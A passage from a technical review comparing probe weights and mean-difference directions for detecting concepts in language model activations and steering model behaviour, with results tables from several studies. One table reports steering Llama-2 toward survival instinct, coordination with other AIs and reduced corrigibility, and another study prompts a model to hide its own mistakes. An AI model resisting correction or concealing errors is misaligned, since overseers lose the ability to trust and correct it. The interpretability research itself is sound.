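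The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. In the formula, w_AᵀTw_B is the covariance between the scores, and each square root is the standard deviation of one probe's scores. The ordinary cosine would equal this correlation only if activations varied equally in every direction.

Ying and colleagues estimate that the activations they studied vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192. A probe can have large weights on the remaining dimensions without much effect on its scores. For example, if two uncorrelated axes have standard deviations of 3 and 0.1, probes with weights (1, 10) and (1, −10) have an ordinary cosine of −0.98, so they look nearly opposite. But the first axis contributes 9 to the variance of each probe's scores and the second only 1, so the correlation between the scores is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Similarly, the definitional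 and empirical probes had an ordinary cosine near zero, although the definitional probe reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements.

The close fit with AUROC follows from a property of least squares. Suppose that w_B is a least-squares fit to the labels of the new data. Its errors are then uncorrelated with every linear score, including that of w_A, and so

corr(score of A, label) = cos_T(w_A, w_B) × corr(score of B, label)

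The last factor is the same for every probe tested on that data. The weighted cosine thus fixes how strongly A's scores correlate with the true labels. Call that correlation ρ. For equally large Gaussian classes with the same covariance,

AUROC = Φ(√2 ρ / √(1 − ρ²))

which gives 0.50, 0.61, 0.73, 0.86 and 0.97 for ρ = 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. These values lie almost on a straight line. Ying and colleagues leave a theoretical explanation of the linear relationship to future work, but this identity probably accounts for most of it. Their probes are logistic regressions, for which it holds only approximately. In their simulations w_B came from discriminant analysis, for which it is exact, so the high R² there (0.957 or more) was to be expected.

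For a least-squares probe, the term Tw_B in the weighted cosine is proportional to the mean difference δ of the new data. Whether an old probe transfers therefore depends on how far apart the new class means are along its weight vector, relative to the spread of its scores.

Computing the weighted cosine requires labels for the new data to obtain w_B, and with those labels one could measure the AUROC directly. The weighted cosine is more useful for correcting earlier arguments. Probes with a near-zero ordinary cosine may give almost the same scores, so such cosines do not justify some researchers' conclusion that models represent truth in unrelated ways for different tasks.

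### From reading to causes

A drop in accuracy on new data doesn't by itself show that a probe relied on the wrong features. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) studies small models trained on a statistical prediction problem. For two quantities the models could use, the share of variance probes explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and 0.34 under a shift. This might have happened because the representation got worse or because the new data contained less information about those quantities. Mallen and colleagues could rule out the second explanation for their models, because a probe trained with correct labels in Bob's contexts did almost as well as one trained in Alice's.

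Successful transfer is also ambiguous, because the probe may be reading a different feature that accompanies the concept in both the training data and the new data. For example, a probe for common belief would pass all of Marks and Tegmark's transfer tests because, as they acknowledge, their simple, uncontroversial statements can't be used to distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

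Mallen and colleagues suggest that the mean difference may transfer well because it is closer to what causes the model's output. They cite Belrose's proof that editing along the mean difference is worst-case optimal, and the idea that causes keep predicting their effects when circumstances change. But the proof concerns predictors that work on the training data, and doesn't guarantee anything about data whose class means have moved. Logistic regression transferred as well as the mean difference overall, which would be odd if closeness to the cause determined how well a direction transfers.

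Equally accurate directions can also differ in how they influence the model. Marks and Tegmark's probes classified the Spanish translations about equally well but had very different effects when added to activations. Ying and colleagues found a sharper contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. They extracted one general truth direction from all their datasets together and 14 specific ones from individual datasets, then added each to the model as it answered factual questions. Most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one, by 0.05 in log-probability on average. The general direction reduced it by 0.07, even though it detected truth across a broad range of data. Both effects are small, and the general direction may have lowered the preference because its training data also included the examples of agreeing with a user.

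## Experiments that steer with one direction or the other

Several groups have compared steering a model with a probe's weights to steering it with the mean difference. The mean difference usually works better, but in many of these comparisons the two edits differ in length as well as direction, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the advantage.

### Truthful answers from attention heads

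Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make LLaMA-7B more truthful on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. They edited the outputs of attention heads, the components that bring in information from earlier tokens. For each head they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones. The best head reached an accuracy of 83.3%, while many others were no better than chance. They then took the most accurate heads (48 in their preferred setting) and shifted each head's output at every token the model generated:

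x → x + ασv

v is a unit vector, σ is the standard deviation of the activations along it, and α is the steering strength. They tried the probe's weights, the mean difference and random directions as v, and searched for the best α separately for each.

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always answering "I have no comment". The last column below gives the KL divergence, which measures how much the edit changed the model's next-token predictions on ordinary web text.

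| Direction | Best α | True × informative | Change in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

The mean difference gained 11.8 points and the probe weights 4.3, but the mean difference also disturbed the model more than four times as much, as measured by KL divergence. We can roughly correct for this because the KL divergence of small edits grows with the square of their strength. If the gain grows in proportion to the strength, a mean-difference edit weakened to match the probe weights' divergence of 0.06 would gain about 5.6 points, only slightly more than the probe weights did.

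The scores also varied across five runs, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points for the mean difference and 1.1 for the probe weights, so the 7.5-point gap in the table is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues used the mean difference for the rest of their experiments. Steering with it raised the score of Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

### Making a model accept false statements

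Marks and Tegmark asked whether a truth direction learned from one kind of statement can change how a model judges another kind. Each prompt contains two labelled translations, such as the claim that the Spanish word "carne" means "meat", marked TRUE. The model then has to label a third translation. They measured the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE".

To find where to intervene, they took two prompts that differed only in whether the last statement named Toronto or Chicago as a city in Canada, and copied activations one at a time from the true version into the false one. One group of activations that affected the answer was at the end of the statement, including its full stop, so they added each truth direction there, or subtracted it to make true statements look false.

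The reported effect is normalised so that it is 0 if the edit changes nothing and 1 if the model labels edited false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels real true ones. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the effect of making false statements look true, and the second is the effect of making true statements look false.

| Training text | 13B, logistic | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic | 70B, mean difference |
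|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

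In the 13B model, steering with the mean difference has a larger effect than steering with the logistic regression direction in every comparison, usually by a factor of two or more. In the 70B model, the effects are nearly equal for directions learned from true and false statements. The mean difference is still better at making false statements look true, but logistic regression is better at making true statements look false in three of the five comparisons.

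### The logistic edit is always shorter

The two edits in this experiment had different lengths. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that, according to its own probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w, the edit is therefore the multiple θ of w that satisfies w·θ = w·δ, which gives

θ = (w·δ / |w|²) w

This is the projection of δ onto the probe direction. Its length is |δ| cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and δ. If the probe's weights are δ itself, the projection is δ. The logistic edit is therefore shorter than the mean-difference edit unless the two directions coincide.

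The choice of scale also limits what the logistic edit can achieve. Suppose the model reads truth through a linear function with weights β. Adding δ changes the reading by β·δ and adding θ changes it by β·θ, so the mean difference is ahead by

β·(δ − θ)

The vector δ − θ is perpendicular to w. If the model reads truth exactly as the probe does, β is a multiple of w and the two edits work equally well. The logistic edit works better only if β has a negative component along δ − θ, which roughly means that β points further from δ than w does.

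In Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, δ is (3, 0) and w points along (1, 2), so the scaled probe edit θ is (0.6, 1.2). The table shows how much each edit changes the model's reading, first with this scaling and then with each edit scaled to length one.

| Model's predictor β | Add δ | Add θ | One unit along δ | One unit along w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.45 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.34 |
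| (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.24 |
| (1, 4) | 3 | 5.4 | 1 | 4.02 |

With β = (1, 1), the mean difference has the larger effect under Marks and Tegmark's scaling, but the probe direction has the larger effect when the two directions have equal length.

In LLaMA-2-13B, for directions learned from true and false statements, the logistic direction has between 0.17 and 0.54 times the effect of the mean-difference direction. Sadeghi and Becker measured cosines between 0.25 and 0.46 for the two directions in other models. If the angles in LLaMA-2-13B are similar, and the effect grows in proportion to length, the difference in length alone could explain most of the gap.

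The same reasoning makes the 70B result more favourable to logistic regression. If its edits were again less than half as long, they did about as well despite being much smaller. But the two directions may lie closer together in the larger model. The model also can't become more than 100% certain, so a shorter edit can match a longer one once both are strong enough.

Adding "smaller than" sentences to the "larger than" sentences made the 13B probes more accurate on the Spanish translations but cut the effect of the mean difference from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising, but length may also explain it. In the 13B model, the mean differences for the two kinds of sentence point in nearly opposite directions, so their average is short, and so is the edit. In the 70B model, where they point in roughly the same direction, the effect hardly changed.

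Comparing the two directions at equal length isn't neutral, because which edit is most efficient depends on how one measures an edit's size. A fairer test is to compare each direction's best result across many strengths, or to compare the directions at strengths that do equal damage to the rest of the model's output.

### Five hundred concepts in Gemma

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, searched over steering strengths on a much larger scale. For each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, they had a language model write 72 training responses containing the concept. They used 72 ordinary responses as negatives. They then computed directions from these responses at two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Gemma-2-9B.

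For the steering test, the edited model answered ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. Wu and colleagues used five of each concept's ten instructions to choose among 14 steering strengths for each method, and the other five to measure the result.

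| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its AUROC | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The mean difference and the probe detect concepts equally well, but the mean difference steers more than twice as well and is ahead at all four layers. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing the feature that best detects the concept in labelled examples raises the AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowers the steering score.

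The search over strengths makes this better evidence than Marks and Tegmark's table, though it doesn't fully remove the problem of length. Wu and colleagues scaled every direction to length one, then multiplied it by one of the 14 factors and by the direction's largest score on any text in the detection data. If activations vary little along a probe's direction, its scores tend to be small, so the same factors produce shorter edits.

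Their probe also differs from the textbook one. Its formula has no offset b, so it has to separate the classes with a plane through the origin. For a least-squares probe with equally large classes labelled +1 and −1, leaving out the offset changes the solution to

w ∝ (T + μμᵀ)⁻¹δ

where T is the total covariance and μ is the overall mean activation. A probe without an offset therefore treats the mean activation as one more source of noise. This turns it further from δ if μ is large and not perpendicular to δ, so some of its poor steering score may come from the missing offset.

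ReFT-r1, a method introduced in the same paper, uses one vector both to detect a concept and to steer with it. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the model likely to produce the responses with the concept, and the vector's own scores determine how strongly it is added. ReFT-r1 detects concepts about as well as the mean difference and steers more than twice as well, so a single direction can be good at both. The mean difference is clearly not the best steering direction for these concepts, but it is the better of two directions that one can compute without looking at the effect of an edit.

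The benchmark's rankings may also depend on how carefully the researchers set up each method. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed in *Steering LLMs?* that autoencoder features selected and labeled with supervision can do much better on the benchmark than Wu and colleagues found, and almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method. Better tuning might improve the probe's results too.

Evidence from image models is mixed. In *SwordBench* (2026), which tests steering on photographs with added watermarks or corruptions, methods based on simple statistics often steered better than trained classifiers despite lower detection scores. But logistic regression, a trained classifier, was one of the four methods that steered perfectly on the watermark test.

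### When the two directions nearly coincide

After their proof about the mean difference, Im and Li tested the mean difference against a classifier's weights by steering Llama-2-7B-chat towards seven behaviours. They used multiple-choice questions, then open-ended ones. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for the mean difference first and the classifier second.

| Behaviour | Multiple choice: probability of the target answer (%) | Open-ended: rating difference | Questions already answered as intended: change (points) |
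|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 69, 42 | 0.22, −0.10 | −9, +9 |
| Corrigibility | 86, 79 | 2.28, 7.58 | −44, +11 |
| One-boxing | 65, 54 | 2.66, 0.09 | −7, +12 |
| Refusal | 88, 79 | 0.40, 0.00 | −34, +3 |
| Self-awareness | 65, 40 | 0.76, 0.00 | −21, +1 |
| Survival instinct | 62, 43 | 0.89, 1.46 | −53, +7 |
| Wealth seeking | 64, 56 | 0.44, 2.52 | −24, +10 |

Corrigibility is willingness to accept correction, and one-boxing is one of the two choices in a puzzle from decision theory. On the multiple-choice questions, the mean difference does better in all seven comparisons, averaging 71% against 56%. It also does better in all seven when the aim is to suppress the behaviour.

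But this is weak evidence about directions, because the two directions were similar. Im and Li plotted the activations for corrigibility and found that the classifier's vector pointed much the same way as the mean difference but was far shorter. They had scaled it to the standard deviation of the activations along it, which is only about half the gap between two equally large classes that are well separated along that direction. They also limited the multiplier to 3 for both methods, so a larger multiplier couldn't make up for the shorter vector.

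The reported training procedure helps explain the similarity. Suppose logistic regression starts from w = 0 and b = 0 with equally large classes. Every predicted probability is then one half, so each positive example pulls w by x/2 and each negative example by −x/2. The average pull is δ/4, so the first training step goes exactly along the mean difference. Only later steps turn the probe away from that direction, and how far depends on the step size, the number of steps and the data.

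The other two columns favour the classifier more. For the open-ended questions, GPT-4 rated how well each answer matched the behaviour on a scale of 1 to 10, and the table gives the difference in rating between adding the vector once and subtracting it once. The classifier has the larger difference on three of the seven behaviours and a higher average (1.65 against 1.09), mostly because of corrigibility.

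The last column covers only the questions on which the unedited model already preferred the target answer. On these questions, editing with the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, while editing with the classifier direction raised it. If the model represented the behaviour through one linear function of the activations, an edit would shift that function's value the same way on every question, so some assumption of the linear account fails here. The mean-difference edit was longer and may have overshot, moving activations that were already on the positive side outside the range that later layers normally receive.

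Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered successfully with probe weights in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a system prompt to hide its own mistakes or to be dismissive of people in distress, then used a logistic regression direction to restore honesty and compassion. At the best layers, honesty reached about 62 to 77 out of 100 and compassion 71 to 78, and the text stayed coherent.

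The probe and the mean difference nearly coincide in this case, so the result isn't evidence that probe directions steer well in general. Their cosines are 0.94 to 0.99, apart from one of 0.80. Herbster and colleagues scale the vector in the same way as Marks and Tegmark, but with a cosine of 0.94 the probe edit is only 6% shorter than the mean difference. The training data probably explain the agreement. Each activation is an average over a whole response, and the two kinds of response form well-separated clusters, so tilting a max-margin classifier away from the mean difference would do little to widen the margin.

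Kirin (2026) reports a small negative result in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*. None of the seven directions tried, including probe weights and a mean difference, consistently helped a 2.6-billion-parameter model reason correctly.

### When the mean difference steers the wrong way

Galeone and colleagues report a clearer failure of steering. They asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia". The model made up an answer to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from layer 5 on, a logistic probe on its activations separated the two kinds perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. They then added the mean difference between the activations for invented and real entities, hoping the model would refuse to answer more often. Instead, it refused less often and made up more answers. They give no figure for the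 size of the effect.

Belrose's theorem that the mean difference moves every admissible predictor in the right direction may not apply to this result, which appears to contradict it. The theorem covers only linear functions that predict the labels better than a constant. Here the labels recorded whether the entity was invented, but the outcome was whether the model refused, so the theorem applies only if the model's tendency to refuse is itself an admissible predictor of invented entities.

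Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction, β, from the model's output vocabulary. They subtracted the average vector of words that open a compliant answer ("The", "Yes") from that of words that open a refusal ("No", "cannot"). In layer 25, activations for invented entities scored 24.9 units lower along β than those for real ones, compared with an average gap of about 7 units along random directions. β·δ is therefore negative, so adding δ lowers the refusal score, as it did in the experiment. These measurements suggest that β wasn't admissible, because the first of Belrose's theorems rules out any β for which β·δ is negative.

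So the admissibility assumption failed. The edit may well have strengthened whatever representation the model has of an entity being invented, but refusal didn't depend on that representation in the expected way. Linearity may also have failed, since later layers can transform the edit before it reaches the output, but the negative sign is enough to explain the result.

A mean difference between questions the model refused and questions it answered would have been closer to what Galeone and colleagues wanted to change. The comparison also isn't evidence in favour of probes, because they didn't report steering with the logistic probe's weights.

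A second detection direction, built from words that open cautious or confident answers, worked better. Adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. Turning it 15 degrees towards the refusal direction gave a vector that, on new questions, raised refusals from 40% to 73% for entities with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for plausible ones such as the "Treaty of Valmora", with one false refusal among 55 real questions. In an earlier trial with only 20 invented entities, every angle from 0 to 90 degrees gave between 80% and 90% refusals, so there is no good evidence that 15 degrees is better than other angles.

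They also describe a vector that both detects and controls a behavior. Gemma normally wraps JSON, a data format, in code markers. The difference between the vocabulary vectors for an opening brace and for a code marker separates wrapped from unwrapped output. Adding this difference in layers 20 to 25 removed the markers every time, while none of 100 random directions did. This success is less surprising than the failure because the vector comes from the output vocabulary and acts close to the output, where it directly raises the log-odds of a brace against a code marker. A direction built from activations with and without the markers was nearly perpendicular to this vector.

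In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama-2-7B-chat with the mean difference on 36 datasets of behaviours. Steering was more reliable when positive and negative activations were better separated along that direction. It was also more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions. In Gemma, however, steering failed where separation was perfect.

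The two results are compatible because their labels mean different things. In Braun's standard set-up, both prompts in a pair contain the same question, but one ends with an answer that shows the behaviour and the other with an answer that doesn't. The mean difference therefore compares the model's states after the two answers, and steering tries to change which answer the model gives. Galeone and colleagues' labels describe the question, and the model can represent the question accurately without acting on that information.

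### What a successful edit proves

If adding v changes the output as intended, the later layers are sensitive to v, which in the linear picture means that β·v is positive. This is informative because a random direction in a high-dimensional space usually has little effect. But it doesn't show whether the model normally uses v to represent the concept.

Wang and Veitch (2025) examine a related inference in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* Researchers often conclude that a model stores a concept in the part where an edit succeeded. Wang and Veitch adapted a method for aligning whole models so that it finds the best edit at a chosen set of locations, and found that the best edits at random locations could be as effective as aligning the full model. A successful edit at one location is therefore little or no evidence that the model encodes the behaviour there.

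The same argument applies to directions. If the output depends on an activation, some change to that activation will alter the output, and a training procedure that uses the output will find it. ReFT-r1's good steering scores are therefore weak evidence that its vectors are the directions in which Gemma represents those concepts.

Successful steering with a mean difference is more informative, because the direction comes from activations alone and could easily have had no effect on the output. Location also mattered more for this simpler kind of edit. When Li and colleagues edited all attention heads instead of only the most accurate ones, the best score was 35.4% instead of 42.3%. This doesn't prove that the selected heads store truth, because the comparison uses one method at different locations rather than the best possible edit at each.

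The success of a mean difference also doesn't show which concept it represents. The last row of Marks and Tegmark's table uses the mean difference between probable and improbable text that isn't about facts. In the 13B model, this direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on judgements of truth, compared with 0.77 and 0.90 for the direction learned from cities. Marks and Tegmark suspect that this is because probability and truth are closely linked in the Spanish translations. Repeating the edits on statements without that close link, such as negated ones, would help to tell the two directions apart.

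Several different directions can also produce the same behaviour. Braun computed mean differences from seven kinds of prompt, which varied in whether they included instructions, worked examples and a given answer. For the same behaviour, the vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well. At most one of them can be the direction in which the model represents the behaviour, if such a direction exists.

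## Experiments that move gradually from the probe to the mean difference

Comparing one probe with one mean difference can't show whether a direction between them would work better, so two studies from November 2026 vary the direction continuously. Sadeghi and Becker steer language models with directions ranging from a covariance-corrected probe to the mean difference δ. Fel and colleagues use a range that continues past δ, and test how well each direction helps stop an image classifier from relying on the background.

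### Steering at an equal side effect

Sadeghi and Becker use the ridge family (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ, with every direction scaled to length one. They express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension, and test 13 values from 0.001τ to 1,000τ. They also test δ itself. They have fewer examples than dimensions, so even the smallest λ doesn't give the true discriminant.

The experiments use LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, each at a layer slightly less than halfway through. The concepts are truthfulness, with answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, with 2,000 Yelp reviews. The experiments compute the directions from half of each dataset and test them on the other half. The probe measure is the AUROC of a direction's scores at the last token of each text. The steering measure is how much pushing activations along the direction changes a log-probability margin. This is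 the margin of the true answer over the most likely false one for truthfulness, and of eight positive words over eight negative ones as the continuation of "Overall, the experience was" for sentiment.

To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker measure each push's side effect on unrelated text. This side effect, K, is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. For each model and concept, they take the K that δ produces at a moderate strength and compare every direction's effect at that same K. These values of K are small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028. For comparison, moving a 50% prediction to about 53% gives a KL divergence of roughly 0.002.

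They tested each direction at only six strengths, so they interpolated with straight lines between neighbouring points. They plotted the effect against √K because K grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small.

Measuring an edit by K is another way of choosing the matrix G from the discussion of known predictors. Here G measures how strongly each direction disturbs predictions on neutral text. If the model reads the concept through β, the most effective small edit for a given K lies along G⁻¹β, which can differ from the direction of δ even if β points exactly along δ. An intermediate direction can therefore beat δ in this test without contradicting the proof that δ is worst-case optimal.

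### Where reading and steering peak

Reading works best near λ = τ for both concepts in all three models, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 at δ. Steering works best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to δ.

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance how to compare the two peaks. For both steering and reading, they group the best value of λ with all values whose results are within one standard error of the best result. They then check whether the steering group is closer to δ than the reading group. It is in all six combinations of model and concept, and the groups never overlap in these main runs.

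The disadvantage of steering with a good probe varies with the concept and the texts. In the table, the first number in each pair comes from the main runs and the second from a control with matched texts. The last column compares δ with the λ that steered best on one part of the test data, using another part for the comparison.

| Concept and model | λ that steers best | Effect at λ = τ, relative to δ | Effect at the chosen λ, relative to δ |
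|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness, LLaMA | 316τ; 100τ–316τ | 0.21, 0.29 | 1.01, 1.04 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 100τ–316τ; 100τ | 0.25, 0.19 | 1.10, 1.08 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 32τ; 3τ–10τ | 0.64, 1.30 | 1.07, 1.87 |
| Sentiment, LLaMA | 32τ; 100τ–316τ | 0.76, 0.22 | 1.31, 1.03 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 32τ; 32τ–316τ | 0.79, 0.34 | 1.56, 1.31 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 10τ–32τ; 10τ–δ | 1.00, 0.54 | 1.27, 0.99 |

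In the main runs on truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ steers only 21% to 64% as strongly as δ, and no direction is clearly better than δ. For sentiment, the best probe steers about as well as δ, and an intermediate direction outperforms δ by 27% to 56%.

Most of that gain comes from a mismatch between the texts used to compute the directions and the prompts used for steering. In the main sentiment runs, the directions come from the first 120 words of each review, but the steering prompt contains only the first 24 words and the phrase "Overall, the experience was". When Sadeghi and Becker computed the directions from the steering prompts themselves, the gain vanished in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. The original δ probably contained features of full reviews that had little to do with sentiment at the end of the prompt, and a partial covariance correction would remove some of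 them.

In Gemma, matching the truthfulness texts had the opposite effect. The matching required removing an instruction from the steering prompt. Without that instruction, the effect of δ fell from 0.56 to 0.19, and even the direction at λ = τ steered 30% more strongly than δ. This shows that a good probe can steer better than δ, although steering still peaked at a larger λ than reading did.

Gemma also has the clearest example of a direction that changes the model's behavior but classifies poorly. Used as a probe, its δ reaches an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but in the main runs it changed the truthfulness margin almost as much as Qwen's δ did, with side effects of similar size.

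### Predicting the effect from the component along δ

Suppose that the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along δ. The effect of a direction is then its strength times its cosine with δ. At equal side effects,

effect of w / effect of δ ≈ (strength allowed for w / strength allowed for δ) × cos(w, δ)

This prediction uses the angles and the side effects, but no measurement of how well w steers. At λ = τ, the cosine is 0.25 to 0.46, and the budget allows a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as for δ. The extra strength doesn't make up for the angle, so the predicted effect is 33% to 63% of δ's.

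Across the 14 directions, the predicted and measured curves have correlations of 0.91 to 1.00. These are high partly because both curves start near zero at the probe end and rise towards δ. The values themselves match well for truthfulness in Qwen, where the prediction at 100τ is 1.11 and the measurement is 1.12. In Gemma, the prediction is too low throughout. For sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, it is too low for the intermediate directions (1.12 and 1.19 at 100τ, against measured values of 1.29 and 1.51). This underestimate means that the part of the push perpendicular to δ must also have helped.

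The intermediate directions disturb neutral text less than δ does for a given length, so the budget allows a stronger push along them. When the prediction is above 1, some of their advantage must come from this stronger push, because a cosine can't exceed 1.

The size of λ is a clue to which part of δ causes the disturbance. At λ = 100τ, the correction noticeably reduces only the weights of axes whose variance is comparable to 100τ or larger. The variances sum to dτ, so at most 40 of the d = 4,096 axes in LLaMA can have a variance above 100τ. The direction at λ = 100τ is therefore roughly δ with smaller components along a few very noisy axes. At λ = τ, the correction also reduces the weights of axes with ordinary variance, and for truthfulness this usually removes much of what steers the model.

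### Other layers, another concept and other models

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths with a coarser set of six directions. The best group of directions for steering was closer to δ than the best group for reading in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where δ had almost no effect. Their rule allows the two groups to overlap as long as one end lies further towards δ, but 55 of the 59 cases had no overlap. Results at neighbouring layers of one model are not independent, so this is broad evidence about depth but little evidence about other models.

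The gain from intermediate directions was less consistent. For truthfulness, it appeared only at some layers. For sentiment, it appeared at every layer where δ steered at all, but the layer sweep used the mismatched texts that had inflated the gain earlier. Rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding the direction to them, kept the two peaks in the same order in the four cases where the rotation could reach the budget.

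The order of the peaks mattered less for steering towards "I don't know". Sadeghi and Becker asked each model 4,000 factual questions and took the mean difference between questions for which none of six answers was correct and questions for which at least one was. They then looked at wrong answers that the model seldom repeated when asked again. Steering along δ turned a further 44%, 30% and 18% of these into abstentions in LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 32%, 28% and 18% for the probe and 7%, 9% and 1% for random directions with the same side effect. The best probes for this concept had a λ of up to 32τ, so they were already closer to δ than the best truthfulness probes were.

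Probes and steering vectors also differ in how well they transfer between models. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models on 12,800 neutral texts and used a different rule to transfer each kind of vector. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. A transferred δ kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own δ, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases.

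The comparison favours the probes, because an AUROC near 1 hardly changes when the classes move somewhat closer together. The probes kept 65% to 79% of the standardised distance between the classes, and by that measure they were ahead in only 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much less well than neutral text, and this poorer fit may account for part of the lost steering effect.

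Using the right transfer rule mattered. Gemma's δ kept 62% to 81% of the native steering effect in the other two models under the rule for displacements, but between −13% and 7% under the rule for probes. The angle between two steering vectors may be a poor guide to how similarly they steer. The sentiment δ transferred from LLaMA had a cosine of −0.17 with Gemma's own, yet it steered Gemma 72% as strongly as Gemma's own did. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large part of Gemma's δ that is unrelated to sentiment and absent from the transferred vector.

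### Continuum regression

Fel and colleagues arrive at their range of directions by a different route. Stone and Brooks (1990), in *Continuum Regression*, introduced a method for combining many correlated measurements into a prediction. It chooses the direction v of length one that maximises

J(v) = R²(v) × V(v)^γ

where R² is the predictivity (the squared correlation between v·x and the label), V = vᵀTv is the total variance along v, and γ ≥ 0 sets how much the variance counts. For two equally large classes, the squared gap (v·δ)² equals 4R²V, so

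J(v) = ¼ (v·δ)² V(v)^(γ−1)

With γ = 0, only predictivity matters, and the maximum lies along the Fisher direction Σ⁻¹δ. With γ = 1, the variance drops out, and the maximum lies along δ. As γ grows, even a small advantage in variance eventually outweighs any fixed advantage in predictivity, so the direction approaches the first principal component, along which the activations vary most regardless of the label.

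For the directions in between, we set the gradient of log J to zero while keeping the length of v at one. This gives

δ/(v·δ) = γv + (1 − γ)Tv/V

For γ below 1, we can rearrange it to

v ∝ (T + λI)⁻¹δ, with λ = γV/(1 − γ)

Replacing T with Σ changes only the vector's length, as it did for the discriminant. Every direction from γ = 0 to γ = 1 therefore belongs to the ridge family that Sadeghi and Becker use. Björkström and Sundberg (1999), in *A Generalized View on Continuum Regression*, proved more generally that any rule that maximises a function of correlation and variance leads to a ridge direction.

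When γ is greater than 1, λ is negative. Along the eigenvectors of T, where the variances are tᵢ, the weights are then proportional to δᵢ/(m − tᵢ), where m = γV/(γ − 1) is larger than every tᵢ. Axes with higher variance therefore get more weight, relative to the others, than they have in δ, whereas a probe gives them less.

Equal steps in γ needn't produce equal steps in direction. Sundberg (2002), in an encyclopedia article also called *Continuum Regression*, notes that the method can jump over an interval of ridge values. This happens in the earlier example with a quiet axis, where δ is (3, 0.3) and the within-class variances are 9 and 0.01. At γ = 0.2 the best direction is 83 degrees from δ, but at γ = 0.3 it is 11 degrees away. A sweep over γ would skip nearly all the directions in between, including those for most values of λ from about 0.01 to 4.

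### Penalising an image classifier along each direction

Fel and colleagues tested these directions on Waterbirds, their task of telling landbirds from waterbirds, where the background always matches the type of bird in training. They kept the image network DINOv2 fixed and trained either a linear or a small nonlinear classifier on its activations, penalising the classifier for relying on the background.

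The penalty takes the slope of the classifier's output along a direction v, multiplies it by the activation's component along v, and averages the square over the images. For a linear classifier with weights u, this is

(u·v)² × average of (v·x)²

so the penalty pushes u towards being perpendicular to v. The test images show each bird on both backgrounds, and the main measure is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background the classifier handles worst. For comparison, a fully trainable version of the network reached 51.6% without a penalty.

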